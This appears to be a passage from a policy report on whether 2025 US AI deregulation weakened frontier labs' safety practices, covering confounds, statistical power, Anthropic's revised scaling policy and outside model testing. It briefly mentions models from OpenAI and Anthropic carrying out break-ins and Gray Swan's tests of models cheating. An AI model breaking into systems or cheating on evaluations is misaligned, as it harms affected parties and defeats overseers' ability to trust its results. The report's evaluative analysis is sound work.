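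The federal reversal of May 2026 confounds everything measured since then, including much of the best evidence. Anthropic's figure for safety compute, METR's access as an embedded evaluator and Gray Swan's cheating tests all came after it. Researchers therefore know more about the months when Washington was tightening policy again than about the earlier months of deregulation they want to judge.

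### When danger changes policy

Dangerous models can also prompt stricter policy. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos "upended the White House's calculus on AI" and led to the June 2026 order on early access to models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the September accord followed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had brought the administration increasing scrutiny. As with the AI Kill Switch Act, a simple comparison of incidents and rules would therefore make oversight look harmful.

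Economists often deal with this problem by measuring the supposed cause before the effect, as Rose did by comparing airlines' accidents with their profits the year before. This works less well when officials act on forecasts. Officials issued the June order in response to what Mythos could do, before criminals had used it to cause a disaster. If more attacks follow such an order, officials may simply have predicted them correctly.

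Companies also influence policy. Max Tegmark told Axios that AI companies had stalled any broad regulation for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". If Tegmark is right, the companies' wish to move fast may have contributed to both deregulation and their own later conduct, and the two would be correlated even if deregulation had no effect.

The evidence of companies' influence is mixed. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reports. Most of that money probably came too late to affect the revocation of 20 January, though it could have affected later decisions. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for AI safeguards, according to CP24, so the industry was not united.

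Company practice has also shaped the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that 11 other companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and that these documents became a basis for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. If a developer already had a framework when such a law took effect, its good behaviour may have little to do with the law.

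### Why the usual comparisons struggle

A before-and-after comparison works best when the policy is the only big change, or when it starts at different times in different places, as the reactor sales did. American AI policy changed for every developer at the same time, in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released its R1 model and alarmed American companies about Chinese competition. The starting date is also unclear, because Republicans had promised in 2024 to repeal Biden's order and companies could have adjusted before January 2025. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists further federal actions in December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026.

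People on both sides draw conclusions from timing alone. Sinha cites Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who observed that significant deregulation preceded the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and the financial crisis of 2009. This is a reason to worry, but a fair test would also count the deregulations that no disaster followed, such as that of the airlines. Trump makes the opposite claim in the June 2026 order in the Federal Register, crediting his administration with "tremendous technological growth" because it cut bureaucratic constraints, but AI was already growing very fast before he took office.

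Comparing the United States with Britain and the European Union, which deregulated less, would probably reveal little because developers sell largely the same models everywhere. If American policy led OpenAI to weaken a safeguard, its customers in Paris would get the weaker version too, and the difference between France and the United States would be zero. A European rule that also improved products sold in Texas would hide the policy's effect in the same way. Chinese developers are more separate, but they have different chips and censorship rules and often learn from American models, so they are a poor guide to what American companies would have done without deregulation.

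The remaining option is to compare companies, but there are only about half a dozen. Rose's study used 30 years of records on 35 airlines, and its main estimate was still imprecise.

The following example uses invented numbers to calculate a study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose three developers had expected American regulation and three had not. Researchers measure how much each company's safety share changed between 2024 and 2026, then compare the two groups' average changes with a t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ. For reasons unrelated to policy, the changes vary between companies with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

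If deregulation cut the share by two points in the first group, the study would detect this only about 16% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need a larger effect or many more companies:

| Companies in each group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 percentage points |
| 6 | 3.6 percentage points |
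| 17 | 2.0 percentage points |

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that safety work used 6% of its research compute. A study of six developers could not be expected to detect a policy's effect on a company with a share that small unless the policy eliminated the company's entire safety programme.

A test that assumes nothing about how the changes are distributed does no better. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if the three that had relied on regulation made the three biggest cuts, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20, and a result that extreme in either direction one time in ten. Measuring the same six companies every quarter would help less than it seems, because a company's safety share in March largely predicts its share in June. Such a study would therefore probably find no significant difference, even if deregulation had done considerable damage.

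### Designs that could still teach something

Researchers can learn more by studying how one practice changed around one dated event. For example, Anthropic's changelog dates each version of its safety policy since September 2023. For each revision, researchers could record what changed and what had happened in the preceding weeks, such as a federal announcement or a rival's release. If commitments mostly weakened after rivals' releases, competition would be a better explanation than federal policy.

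A short window excludes slow trends but can still contain two events. Anthropic announced its conditional pause policy on 24 February 2026, the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met its chief executive and threatened to blacklist the company.

Researchers could also compare developers that a rule covers with those it does not. California's heaviest duties start at $500 million of revenue in the previous year, so a growing company can become subject to them on a known date even if its attitude to safety has not changed. Researchers could compare its conduct before and after that date with that of companies still below the threshold. Few companies cross the threshold, but each one that does adds a case. Researchers could also use the staggered dates of CAISI's testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 and three other companies signed in 2026. However, companies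 chose whether to sign, and those that did may already have been more careful.

These comparisons would measure the effect of adding a duty, but in 2025 the government removed one. Removing a duty may not undo its effect, because a company may keep a testing team it first hired to satisfy a regulator. Still, if strong duties turn out to change very little, the loss of a weak reporting duty probably changed very little too.

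Comparing a single company's testing for two dangers would avoid the differences between companies. The threshold in the June 2026 order covers hacking but not biology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside testing for hacking rises from 10 days per model to 20 after the order, while testing for biology rises from 10 to 14. The difference-in-differences estimate of the order's effect is the 10-day rise minus the 4-day rise, or 6 days. Rivals, investors and a new chief executive would affect both kinds of testing, so their effects would mostly cancel out. But models were also becoming much better at hacking in 2026, which would have attracted more testers even without the order.

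### What companies gave as their reasons

With so few companies, it may be more useful to find out why each one made a particular decision. Anthropic's change to its pause policy is the best-documented case.

In its announcement, Anthropic explained that it had hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", in which other companies adopted similar promises and governments eventually made them law. It also expected that a model crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade others to act. It judged that companies had followed to some extent, but that the evidence was too ambiguous and the federal government had not acted. It gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

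- Tests could not settle how dangerous a model was. A long laboratory trial on biological risk gave unclear results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
- The political climate was against regulation, with policy now favouring competitiveness and growth.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The think tank RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

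Deregulation clearly affected only one of the three, the political climate. Tests would have been just as ambiguous under another president, though a more interested government might have helped with security. Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly over the previous three years, but Biden was president for nearly two of those, so part of its complaint was about rules that had never existed rather than rules Trump removed.

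Other explanations from Anthropic and its staff put less weight on federal policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", CP24 reports. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" as well as a lack of effective regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving an employee's personal views, says the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thought the old strategy of specific commitments had been a mistake from the start.

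Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the change to its safety policy had nothing to do with its negotiations with the Pentagon, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols*. The Pentagon was putting pressure on Anthropic in those negotiations, and Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* quotes a Pentagon strategy which held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the denial is believable, because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude, not a weaker promise to pause training. Anthropic also kept refusing to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, at the risk of losing a $200 million contract. The denial concerns only the contract dispute, so it does not contradict what Anthropic had written about the political climate.

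A company that breaks a promise has a reason to blame circumstances, so its account deserves some suspicion. The announcement is still modest evidence for the critics' hypothesis, because it describes the mechanism they predicted: companies would give up burdensome promises once they stopped expecting the law to require the same thing. It does not establish that Anthropic would have kept the promise under a different president. There is also no known model that Anthropic released under the new policy but would have held back under the old one.

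No other frontier developer appears to have publicly cited federal policy as a reason for weakening a safety practice. OpenAI's 2025 clause about adjusting its requirements refers to rivals. The lack of such statements is only weak evidence that policy didn't matter, because companies seldom announce that they have become less careful.

Internal documents would be much more informative. A draft of the conditional pause policy from October 2024 would be strong evidence that deregulation did not cause it. An email from February 2025 proposing to cancel a red-team exercise because the government would no longer ask for the results would be strong evidence that deregulation did have an effect. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal such documents, because a court can order a company to hand over records it would not volunteer. Congress can also question executives under oath. Filings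 to investors are useful too, because executives face legal liability for misleading statements and researchers can compare the wording across filings. But Anthropic's filings begin only in October 2026, so they can't show what changed in 2025.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Deregulation may have done most of its damage by preventing rules that governments would otherwise have adopted, and no indicator would show this. A developer that never had to obtain a license may have the same safety share, testing time and incident count as before.

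The June 2026 order is a rare case in which the stricter version that was dropped is on record. Trump had been due to sign that version on 21 May, and it would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days before release. He cancelled the signing after technology executives and some advisers objected, telling reporters that the order "could have been a blocker", Cybersecurity Dive reports. The order he signed twelve days later allows 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) attributes the shorter period to David Sacks, a Trump adviser outside the White House, and adds that some people involved had wanted to make testing mandatory. An indicator of outside testing would show the new framework as an improvement on having none, but would not show that officials had given up 60 days of access. The longer period might have had less effect than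 its length suggests, since companies could have declined to take part.

Most rules that a policy prevents are never drafted, so the effect of losing them can only be estimated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a different administration would have had a 15% chance of obtaining a law by 2026 that cut catastrophic risk by 40%. Deregulation would then have prevented an expected 6% reduction in risk (0.15 × 0.40), even if every company behaved as it would have otherwise. Reasonable people could put the chance of such a law anywhere from almost zero to more than a half. The critics' hypothesis could therefore be true even if every indicator stayed flat, which makes it hard to disprove. Its supporters should name the rule they think was lost and say how likely it was.

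### The data that would help

Some of the missing history probably still exists in companies' records. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve. A company that can reconstruct its models' loss over several years can probably also reconstruct how much compute it gave to safety.

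The records should start before 30 October 2023, when Biden signed the order that created the reporting duty. Researchers could then check whether companies changed their conduct when the duty began. If they did not, the end of the duty is less likely to explain a later change.

| Data | Who could collect them | Starting from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of compute and staff each quarter, under one fixed definition | Developers, with an outside auditor | January 2023 |
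| For each model, the days and depth of outside testing before release | CAISI, the UK AISI and private evaluators | The first agreements in 2024 |
| For each safeguard, when work began, when it started working and how capable the models were | Developers, in their safety frameworks | Models released in 2024 |
| Serious incidents, with the hours that AI agents were in use | California, the EU's AI Office and developers | August 2025 in Europe, January 2026 in California |
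| Results of old and new models on the same safety tests | Gray Swan and the UK AISI | Models from 2023 |
| Drafts, minutes and emails about changes to safety policy | Developers to preserve, courts and Congress to obtain | January 2024 |

Developers should not be the only ones to assemble these records, since they could choose a flattering definition of safety work. METR is well suited to assemble the private data. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to regularly assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to publish reports that combine these assessments for the industry. But METR needs companies' consent, so a developer with something to hide could refuse. A government could compel every developer to take part, though the US federal government has shown little interest in doing so.

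Researchers should also save public documents as they appear. Cybersecurity Dive noticed that NIST had taken down its announcement of the May 2026 testing agreements without explanation.

The next chance to collect a proper baseline ends on 1 January 2027, when New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect. If developers record their testing time, safety compute and incidents for the last months of 2026, researchers can measure what changes when the new duties begin. Without those records, researchers will lack a proper baseline for these laws, as they now do for the deregulation of 2025.
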